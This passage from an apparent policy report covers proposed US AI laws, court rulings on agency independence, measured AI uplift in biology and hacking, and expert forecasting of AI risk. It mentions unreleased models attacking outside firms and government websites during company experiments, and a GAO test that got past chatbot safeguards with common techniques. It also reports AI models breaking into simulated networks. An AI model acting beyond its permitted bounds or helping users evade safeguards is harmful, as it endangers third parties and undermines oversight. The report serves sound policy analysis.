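| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | State legislature | The developer | As in California | Safety frameworks |
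| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | State legislature | The developer, with a yearly outside audit | As in California | Safety frameworks |
| EU AI Act | In force; the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models date from August 2026 | European Parliament and member states | The developer, unless the Commission intervenes | EU courts | A list of models with systemic risk; most technical documents stay confidential |
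| FRONTIER Act, July text | Introduced in July, since revised | Congress | The developer, unless the Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order | Hearing, then federal courts | Safety frameworks, reports on new models and redacted audits |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals that were before Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. They would also leave stronger state laws in place, which the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and would set no binding federal safety standards.

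Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would in effect put into law the administration's current practice, now based on an unpublished framework. Like FRONTIER, the act would rely on independent verification organisations, which are private bodies whose independence is open to question.

The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three and the only one with sponsors from both parties, though it is still a discussion draft. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal use and release. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promises "strong government oversight and due process", with emergency powers for serious and immediate dangers.

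Much of the pressure for these bills came from accidents, not misuse. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes company experiments in the summer of 2026 in which unreleased models attacked outside firms and government websites. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups cited such incidents when they asked the Senate to let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding standards. A regulator created after accidents may still be useful against dispersed misuse, but its mandate has to name both dangers, because a model that never escapes its test environment can still help a stranger attack a hospital.

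### What the US courts have done to independent agencies

American agencies have lost a protection that an expert AI regulator would want. Under the *Chevron* doctrine of 1984, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court overruled it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion, which courts must respect within constitutional limits. If a law banned "unacceptably dangerous" models, a developer could ask a judge to decide what the phrase covered, but the judge would have much less to decide if the law told the regulator to set the standard. The ruling thus gives legislatures a reason to say exactly what they are delegating, which defenders of a limited mandate want anyway.

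The other protection was job security. After *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), Congress could bar presidents from dismissing the heads of certain agencies without cause. President Trump fired Rebecca Kelly Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in his favour. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* and held that such protection is unconstitutional for the heads of agencies that exercise executive power, as the law firm Sidley explains in *The End of the Independent Agency*.

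The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in *Trump v. Cook* that a governor of the Federal Reserve could stay in office while she challenged her dismissal, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* calls this ruling narrow because it was based on the administration's failure to let her argue her case. But in *Slaughter*, Chief Justice John Roberts had also named the Federal Reserve as an office that doesn't necessarily hold executive power, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports. A regulator that orders companies to withdraw AI models almost certainly does hold such power, so Congress probably couldn't protect the head of an AI agency from dismissal as it protects central bankers.

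Roberts's defense of the ruling resembles the case for a limited mandate. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* quotes him as saying that only removable officials remain "accountable to the President, and the President to the people". However, Tucker's argument from commitment requires that elected politicians be able to bind themselves. A president who wants a model released can now dismiss the official who is blocking it, even if Congress created the post to resist that kind of pressure. The experts' power is easy to take back, but the president can do so without the consent of the legislature that granted it.

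The ruling has little effect on the three federal bills, because they put the regulator inside a department that already answers to the president. It matters more to a proposal by Adam Hamilton, a senator-elect from Kansas, for an AI agency modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The dissenting justices in *Slaughter* named that commission among the agencies whose heads a president could now remove without cause. The ruling doesn't cover state agencies, so a state could still create a board whose members are protected from such removal. California's SB 1047 would have set up a Board of Frontier Models, according to a 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but Newsom vetoed the bill. That board's members would not necessarily have had this protection.

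Kornbluh proposes to rely less on the independence of officials and more on the wording of the law. The statute would impose specific duties and firm deadlines on the agency, give it a dedicated source of funding, and let citizens and state attorneys general sue to enforce the rules. This would help against an agency that does nothing, but less against one that meets every deadline with weak standards, because a court can tell whether an agency acted more easily than it can judge whether the decision was wise.

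### Value choices inside technical thresholds

One objection to limited mandates is that the experts still end up choosing the aims. The July version of FRONTIER counted a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. These figures are moral choices, though they look technical, because they treat one death or serious injury as equivalent to $20 million of property damage. The words "single incident" also affect which harms count. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, they weren't in the Great American AI Act, the federal draft that preceded the bill. Ten attacks that killed 40 people each could have met the draft's threshold but wouldn't meet the bill's.

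Congress would at least vote on those numbers. Private verification organisations would make a more troubling choice when judging whether a model's "anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk". Suppose a model is worth $20 billion to society, and the feared attack would cost $1 trillion. If assessors put the chance of the attack at 0.5%, the expected loss is $5 billion and the model passes. At 5%, the loss is $50 billion and it fails. When experts disagree by that much, the assessor has to decide how cautious to be, which auditing skill cannot settle.

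The SAFE AI Act would delegate an even larger choice. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, and they welcome it as the first bill to address the pace of AI development directly. But few questions are more political than how fast a society should develop its most powerful technology, and an agency that decided this would be near the top of the ladder of expert authority.

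The usual reply, which is true, is that every law leaves some value choices to officials, and that those choices are easier to find when an agency has to publish its reasons. But publishing them helps only if somebody reads them. A legislature can do better by voting on how much weight to give a mass-casualty attack and which estimate to use when experts disagree, while leaving the estimates themselves to the experts. Legislators may not want to be held responsible for such numbers, but if they refuse to choose, the experts will have to choose for them.

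### Slow legislatures

The opposite objection is that elected bodies act too slowly. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance group Fathom, says AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with". He wants competing private verifiers in place of detailed rules. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the counterexample of FRONTIER, which went from a discussion draft to a bill in only seven weeks. But more than four months later, Congress still hadn't passed it.

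A law takes time to pass, and often more time to take effect. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months. If Congress passed the act in January 2027, those measures would apply from about July 2028. By then, if open-weight models stay within a year of the frontier, anyone could download a model as capable as the best one that existed when the act passed.

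FRONTIER's July text also made it easier to narrow the mandate than to widen it. The official in charge could raise the computing-power and revenue thresholds that determine which developers the rules cover, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. This suits people who worry about an agency that keeps expanding, but it is a poor fit for dispersed misuse, because the danger spreads over time to smaller and cheaper models.

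Kornbluh has a good answer to delay within the agency. If the agency missed a deadline, default rules that Congress had already written would take effect automatically, as Congress once arranged for hazardous waste. Senator Mark Kelly's framework is simpler and gives technical and security agencies six months to publish hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires.

Neither solves the problem of a legislature that stops acting. Suppose a regulator can lower a threshold overnight when a small model turns out to be dangerous. If the change lapses after six months unless Congress confirms it, deadlock will remove the protection, but if it lasts until Congress repeals it, deadlock makes the experts' decision permanent. The better default depends on which mistake is easier to correct. A company that hosts a model can withdraw it if an expired restriction turns out to have been needed,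 so restrictions on hosted models could safely lapse. Nobody can recall published weights, so the case is stronger for keeping a ban on publishing them until the legislature votes to end it.

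## How much harm dispersed users can do, and whether defence keeps up

The case for keeping a model's weights private depends on how much those weights would help an attacker. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more harm a person can do with an AI model than with other available means. Suppose AI multiplies the number of successful attacks by *u*, counting both the extra people who try and the extra attempts that work. Keeping the model from every attacker then prevents at most 1 − 1/*u* of the attacks. That is 29% if *u* is 1.4, 62% if it is 2.6 and 99% if it is 100. The rest would have succeeded without AI, so only controls on materials or better defences could stop them.

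### Novices and biology

The largest public trial of AI's help with laboratory biology ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience and were given eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety filters. Nobody taught the participants any techniques, and the staff who assessed their work didn't know who had used AI.

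Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% in the internet group, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.6.

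This is only weak evidence that AI doesn't help. So few people finished that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. The organisers also made the work easier than a real attempt by supplying the laboratory and materials, splitting the work into separate tasks and simplifying some of them. But they made it harder by forbidding participants to study at home and by stopping after eight weeks, when a determined attacker could take years. Nine of the 153 beginners finished the core tasks, so a lack of training doesn't always stop somebody who has a well-stocked laboratory.

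AI helped much more with problems that people could solve at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of biology problems to 57 novices, 47 of whom had a technical background, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest set. Novices with AI answered over 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy was about three and a half times as high. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken, although the experts had at most half an hour per question and couldn't use AI.

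The exception was a long virology problem on which the internet group scored slightly higher than the AI group. Everyone was given the key scientific paper for this problem, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that finding it would have been the hardest part. An omission in the instructions makes the result less reliable, but the result fits the idea that much of AI's benefit to novices is quick access to public knowledge.

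The developers' own trials had similar results to the computer study. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's 2025 trials found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to the company's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Earlier studies of this kind had as few as eight participants. More recently, according to Kornbluh, a Stanford biosecurity expert told the *New York Times* that a chatbot had described in vivid detail how to release a superbug. That is alarming, but it concerns planning, and the laboratory trial suggests that carrying out a plan is much harder.

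One reason is that people learn manual techniques better by watching than by reading. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models also often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. The need for manual practice may last a long time, but errors like the wrong sequences tend to become rarer in newer models. Both studies used models from 2025, so repeating them with models from late 2026 could show considerably more uplift.

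### Breaking into networks

Breaking into a computer network needs no manual skill, and AI has become much better at it in 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, according to the British AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

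Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the test network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts. The chief executive of the institute that ran the test wrote that they had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

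The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses that the result doesn't show that a member of the public could use the model to break into a real company.

The missing security team may matter most, because these models seem weakest at avoiding detection. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, the model scored 100% on small challenges in attacking networks and finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% on evading detection, almost the same as its predecessor. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened ones.

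That last finding seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rating. OpenAI calls a model's cyber abilities "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or can carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The institute said its results support that rating for both models. The wide range of systems that count as "hardened" may partly explain the mismatch, since Zero Energy had strong controls but nobody actively defending it.

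The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra for only four days. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that limited time and access can lead outside testers to miss dangerous abilities or overestimate them. The model succeeded in all twelve runs, which is hard to dismiss as an overestimate. If it had failed throughout the four days, it would have been risky to conclude that it couldn't do the task.

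Real attackers have so far been less inventive. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). These attacks exploit familiar weaknesses. The tools give a typical attacker no new capability, but they make attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The NCSC attributes this largely to hacking software that anyone can obtain, cheap open models, and illegal resellers of access to hosted models.

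AI is also letting less skilled people carry out cyberattacks. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, argue that the skill needed for offensive hacking has dropped sharply. They cite the JadePuffer operation of July 2026 as the first documented case of a language model carrying out an entire ransomware attack. They expect AI to favour attackers in the short term, though it may eventually give more people access to good defence. In software, then, *u* has probably grown so far because there are more attempted attacks, not because each one does more harm.

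### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. In early November the head of the NCSC said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) also reports that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

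That may be changing. Later the same month, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Some attackers may have used AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway, so the total number of attacks may not have grown as much.

Finding a security flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, suggest that the immediate problem may be that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them. They also note that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions, and getting better at finding flaws does little to fix those failings.

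After a software maker fixes a flaw, its customers still have to install the fix, which can be slow or impossible for industrial equipment. *AI Attacks on OT* (2026), by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, advises operators who can't patch within three days to reduce their systems' exposure to the internet. This works whatever AI model the attacker has, and operators don't need AI to do it.

Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so attacks will probably grow while automated defences struggle to keep pace (reported in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). For example, a hospital that lets an AI agent change its live systems risks shutting down its own wards, while an attacker doesn't have to worry about causing such disruption.

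### How far open-weight models lag

The Singapore document's estimate that open-weight models lag by 3 to 12 months covers many abilities. The best recent evidence on hacking comes from a joint British and American government test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski give these results:

| Test | Leading closed models | Kimi K3 |
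|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step simulated company network | 28.5 steps | 17 steps |
| Complete break-ins per ten runs | 6 or 7, for the strongest | 1 |
| Most severe type of exploit, in 41 tasks | 20, for the most capable | 0 |

Closed models had first completed this network in April, so by that measure Kimi K3 was only about three months behind. It was clearly further behind on exploits, where the best closed models succeeded in about half of the tasks and Kimi K3 never did. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the table compares what the models can do, not what ordinary customers can get from them. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

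A low success rate matters less if an attacker can keep trying. If one attempt in ten succeeds, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. But if someone is monitoring the network, the failed attempts also give defenders several warnings. The rate is very uncertain, because one success in ten runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to above 40%.

If the 3-to-12-month estimate holds for the December result, an open-weight model that can break into a network like Zero Energy will appear between about March and December 2027. It will take longer if danielms is right that the gap is widening. But a competitor can shorten the lag by learning from a hosted model's answers, and Kornbluh says Chinese laboratories have used tens of thousands of fake accounts to copy American models. Weak identity checks therefore let in attackers and also competitors, who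 may later publish what they have learned.

### How well safeguards hold

Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested four leading chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and got plans for bombings and power-grid attacks. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, their requests triggered safeguards on every platform. The platforms refused, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got around these measures with common techniques. They then checked with experts and through their own research that the plans were viable. None of the information was new, but the chatbots put it together within hours, which might otherwise have taken weeks or months.

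Safeguards also differ greatly between companies. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes a late 2025 test in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN had testers pose as 13-year-old boys planning violence. Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. At the extremes, ASIS International reports, Perplexity helped every time, while Claude discouraged the attacker in 76% of responses. An attacker can choose the most helpful chatbot, so the strictest company's safeguards protect the public only from people who don't try another one.

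In the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the novices with AI did not mention any difficulty getting past the safeguards. Some may have had difficulty without mentioning it, so the figure may overstate how easy it was.

Newer safeguards are stronger, at least by the developer's own measure. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times with Astra would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. Raising the refusal rate to 95% would lower this chance to 40%, but cutting the user off after three attempts would lower it to 23% without any improvement in the model. A real attack usually needs many forbidden answers, which makes the attacker's task harder than this calculation implies.

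Companies can therefore gain a lot by identifying suspicious users and keeping them out. OpenAI makes the model more cautious with accounts it considers high-risk and looks for warning signs across several of their conversations. However, someone who can open a new account or buy access from an illegal reseller gets another three attempts.

### What to restrict, and for how long

In biology, physical materials currently seem to be the best thing to control. If AI makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed, withholding it from everyone would prevent about 29% of successful attempts, or 62% at the top of the trial's range. Both figures would be higher if AI also persuaded more people to try. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that controls on materials work against attackers whether or not they use AI. These controls matter even more if AI is making laboratory skill more common.

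Restrictions on hosted models probably can no longer stop the biological abilities of mid-2025 models from spreading, because open-weight models already have them if the lag in biology is at most a year. Restrictions could still delay the spread of newer models' additional abilities by 3 to 12 months. That delay would be much more valuable if a new trial found that *u* was 10, because withholding a model could then prevent up to 90% of attacks. But a year is too short to prepare hospitals and vaccines for an unknown pathogen, so governments would have to use the time mainly to tighten control of materials.

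The same holds for bombings. When chatbots refuse to help, a planner may have to spend weeks or months on research instead of hours, which gives the police more time to notice the plot. But the information is public, so limits on explosive ingredients, such as Europe's on ammonium nitrate, probably matter more.

Software attacks require no comparable materials that could be controlled. Happe and colleagues point out that a biological laboratory is expensive to set up, while an attacker can start using a ready-made AI model for almost nothing. For someone with no hacking skills, *u* could be very large, so withholding a model might prevent nearly all of the attacks that person could make. But this protection probably lasts only 3 to 12 months, and defenders without the model can't use it to find flaws in their own systems.

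Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore largely right to put response first in cybersecurity, though a temporary restriction can still help if defenders get access while it lasts. At the moment, AI seems to find flaws faster than organisations can fix them. If so, another three months of searching will mostly add to the backlog. Paying maintainers to repair flaws, and helping hospitals and utilities install the repairs or take vulnerable equipment off the internet, would probably protect more people than a slightly longer restriction.

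## How well experts predict danger

Whether to repair hospitals' computers or keep a model private depends on what models can do now, what they will soon be able to do, and how likely someone is to cause a catastrophe with them. These judgements call for different skills. Laboratories can test what a model can do now, and events eventually show whether a forecast of future abilities was right. But we may never find out whether 1% was the right estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and the case for drastic control depends most on this estimate.

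### Forecasting change

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of expert forecasting. Over almost 20 years he questioned 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism, and by 2003 he had analysed more than 82,000 predictions, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert said how likely each was. Tetlock checked whether events that experts rated at 10% happened about 10% of the time, and how consistently the experts gave higher probabilities to events that happened than to those that didn't.

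Collins reports in *Expert Political judgment* that the experts in Philip Tetlock's study barely beat a rule that gave every outcome a one-in-three chance. They did beat Berkeley undergraduates, but they were no better in their own field than outside it. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says that events experts were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time. He still thinks experts are very good at asking insightful questions and imagining possible futures. Those skills are useful in an adviser, but they don't show that someone should have the final say.

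Experts whom Tetlock calls foxes, who drew on many ideas, predicted better than those he calls hedgehogs, who explained everything with one big idea. When events surprised them, foxes changed their estimates by about 59% of the amount probability theory required, and hedgehogs by only 19%. An agency devoted to a single danger may well attract hedgehogs.

Tetlock's questions were about politics and economics. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was closer to this report's subject. Its 169 participants were specialists in dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and "superforecasters" with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have known answers so far, and finds the two groups almost equally accurate.

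Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Specialists had given an 8.6% chance of this happening by then, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four such measures of AI progress, specialists gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. Specialists may have done better because they expected more progress in every field, rather than because they understand AI better. They were further off than superforecasters on green technology. They expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million.

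A newer panel of 339 experts has made similar mistakes. In late 2025 its median member expected the best AI model to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, although a reader pointed out that this meant solving only five of 15 problems. In spring 2026 the panel's median member expected AI to be able to complete software tasks 3.4 hours long with 80% reliability by the end of the year. According to the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a preview of Anthropic's Mythos had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

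The panel also gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. AI helped prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. This early success is consistent with a 60% forecast, but a quarter of the experts had put the chance below 30%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier, forecasters had still expected this proof in 2035.

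A government that wanted to follow the experts would also have to decide which ones. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to each expert's stated uncertainty and the other half to disagreement between experts. Choosing one profession over another wouldn't help much, since computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists gave similar answers on average. The heads of the leading AI companies were the outliers, predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

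### AI and epidemics

The forecasts most relevant to dispersed misuse come from Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. They asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 in 2028. Some of the specialists had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, and they may worry about such an epidemic more than most biologists do.

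In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median specialist put the risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. The median estimate was 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if leading models also had closed weights and strong protection against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and the law required DNA companies to screen customers and orders.

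Most participants in the survey thought AI wouldn't match top virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Most of these specialists were therefore wrong by at least five years. They could have learned more by testing the latest models than by consulting one another.

A follow-up, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, found the opposite error. Before the results of the 2025 laboratory trial with novices came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many of the novices would complete the core tasks.

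| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster's prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Median prediction of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Median virologist's prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate predictions, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for beginners. But there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant.

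The two errors are compatible. Biologists underestimated how soon AI would pass a difficult test and overestimated how much it would help novices do lab work. Someone who looks only at test scores will therefore exaggerate the present danger, but relying on the trial alone could mean missing how fast the models are improving.

The forecasts of risk are harder to reconcile. The first group had said that the risk would be 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. After AI had done so, the second group's median estimate for the same year was 0.3%, the same as the first group's starting figure. The panels were different, but the second question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should if anything have raised the estimate. Perhaps passing the test meant less than it had seemed to in advance. A government that had treated 1.5% as settled expert judgement would have acted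 on an estimate that most of the second panel didn't share.

### Estimating the chance of catastrophe

Debate does little to resolve disagreements over such forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists in the 2022 tournament were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. Although the participants had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments, neither group changed the other's views much.

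The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their views on long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of participants was not consistently more or less worried than the rest, so trusting the better short-run forecasters would not settle how large the long-term risk is.

Waiting won't settle the matter soon either, because a decade without a large man-made epidemic is likely whether the yearly risk is 0.3% or 1.5%.

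Estimates of catastrophe also depend on forecasts of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progressed slowly until 2030, and a 10% chance if it progressed rapidly. The same panel has tended to underestimate the speed of AI progress, so its overall estimate of the danger may be too low, though even the 10% figure is a guess about something that has never happened.

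Experts may be more useful for ranking dangers than for estimating how likely each one is. In the 2022 tournament, both groups thought biological risks were less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. The 2026 panel considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI leads to at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Its members most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, and they ranked deliberate use of AI as a weapon below these. If the panel is right, an authority that focused on would-be bioterrorists could miss the more likely disasters.

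### Assumptions that experts share

The Castle Bravo test shows how a whole profession can make the same mistake. On 1 March 1954, the United States tested this hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15 (Wellerstein 2014, *Castle Bravo at 60*). The fuel contained two isotopes (forms) of lithium, and the designers assumed that only one would react. That isotope made up only about 40% of the lithium, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, so they had treated more than half of the lithium as inert.

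The wind also changed and carried radioactive fallout over inhabited islands. The Atomic Energy Commission knew that fallout could travel far downwind, but at its earlier Pacific tests it had generally mapped only the fallout that went upwind. It therefore had little data to correct its expectations.

These scientists knew far more about bombs than any legislator, and they were predicting the behaviour of a device they had built. An experiment on the lithium isotope they neglected might have helped, but a second opinion from a colleague who made the same assumption about lithium wouldn't have, just as adding jurors does little for accuracy when they all rely on the same evidence. The designers at least discovered their error at once, because the test gave them a number to compare with their prediction.

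Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that American nuclear experts have shared a distorted picture of the past since the 1960s. The word "proliferation" comes from biology, where it describes cells multiplying by themselves, and it suggests that nuclear weapons spread the same way. Some experts feared this spread and others, such as Kenneth Waltz, thought it would make the world safer, but both sides expected it to continue.

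Nuclear weapons have spread less than many experts predicted. Even by the most pessimistic count, only 39 states had engaged in nuclear weapons activities by 2010. Of those that wanted a weapon, 28 gave up and ten succeeded. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan returned the ones they had inherited to Russia. Egypt dropped its programme in the early 1970s, although its military position against Israel had worsened and Israel's own programme had become better known.

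Forecasters persistently overestimated how many states would acquire nuclear weapons. They were also slow to accept good news. When no nuclear weapons turned up in Iraq in 2003, experts first suggested that Iraq had moved them to Syria or destroyed them just before the invasion. Pelopidas calls the resulting bias conservative because experts lent authority to existing policy, debating how fast or how hard to pursue it but seldom proposing anything different.

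Governments that expected dozens of nuclear states tried hard to prevent them, and the predictions may have failed because those efforts succeeded. Pelopidas only partly answers this objection. He points out that Libya and South Africa gave up their nuclear weapons programs without a nuclear ally to protect them, while Britain and France built weapons although they had one. This is evidence against the idea that an ally's protection explains restraint, but it doesn't show that export controls and inspections achieved nothing.

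His history is also less reassuring about individuals than about states. The world may survive if a fifth of countries are interested in a weapon and a twentieth acquire it, but if a far smaller share of millions of people did the same, the result could be disastrous. The lesson for AI is to study what people try to do as well as what they could do, because many states that were able to build a bomb never did, and a forecast based only on capability would have been badly wrong.

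### The GPT-2 alarm

OpenAI raised an early false alarm about AI. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs, and withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse in bulk. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Opponents of restrictions still cite the episode when a company calls a new model dangerous.

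Defenders of OpenAI's decision to delay the full release of GPT-2 reply that the company couldn't have known in advance that the model was fairly harmless. They add that the nine-month delay did little damage, that gradual release gave outsiders time to study the model, and that the industry needed practice before it built a dangerous one. These are good reasons for a short delay, though each false alarm makes the next warning less credible. OpenAI was also wrong mainly about timing, since people do now use AI for scams and fakes on a large scale, but with much better models than GPT-2.

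In 2019, OpenAI could only imagine what malicious users might do with GPT-2. There was better evidence when Anthropic withheld Mythos in 2026, because the model had broken into the British AI Security Institute's simulated network. Governments could reasonably ask for a demonstration like this before accepting a company's claim that its model is too dangerous to release.

### Would anyone else do better?

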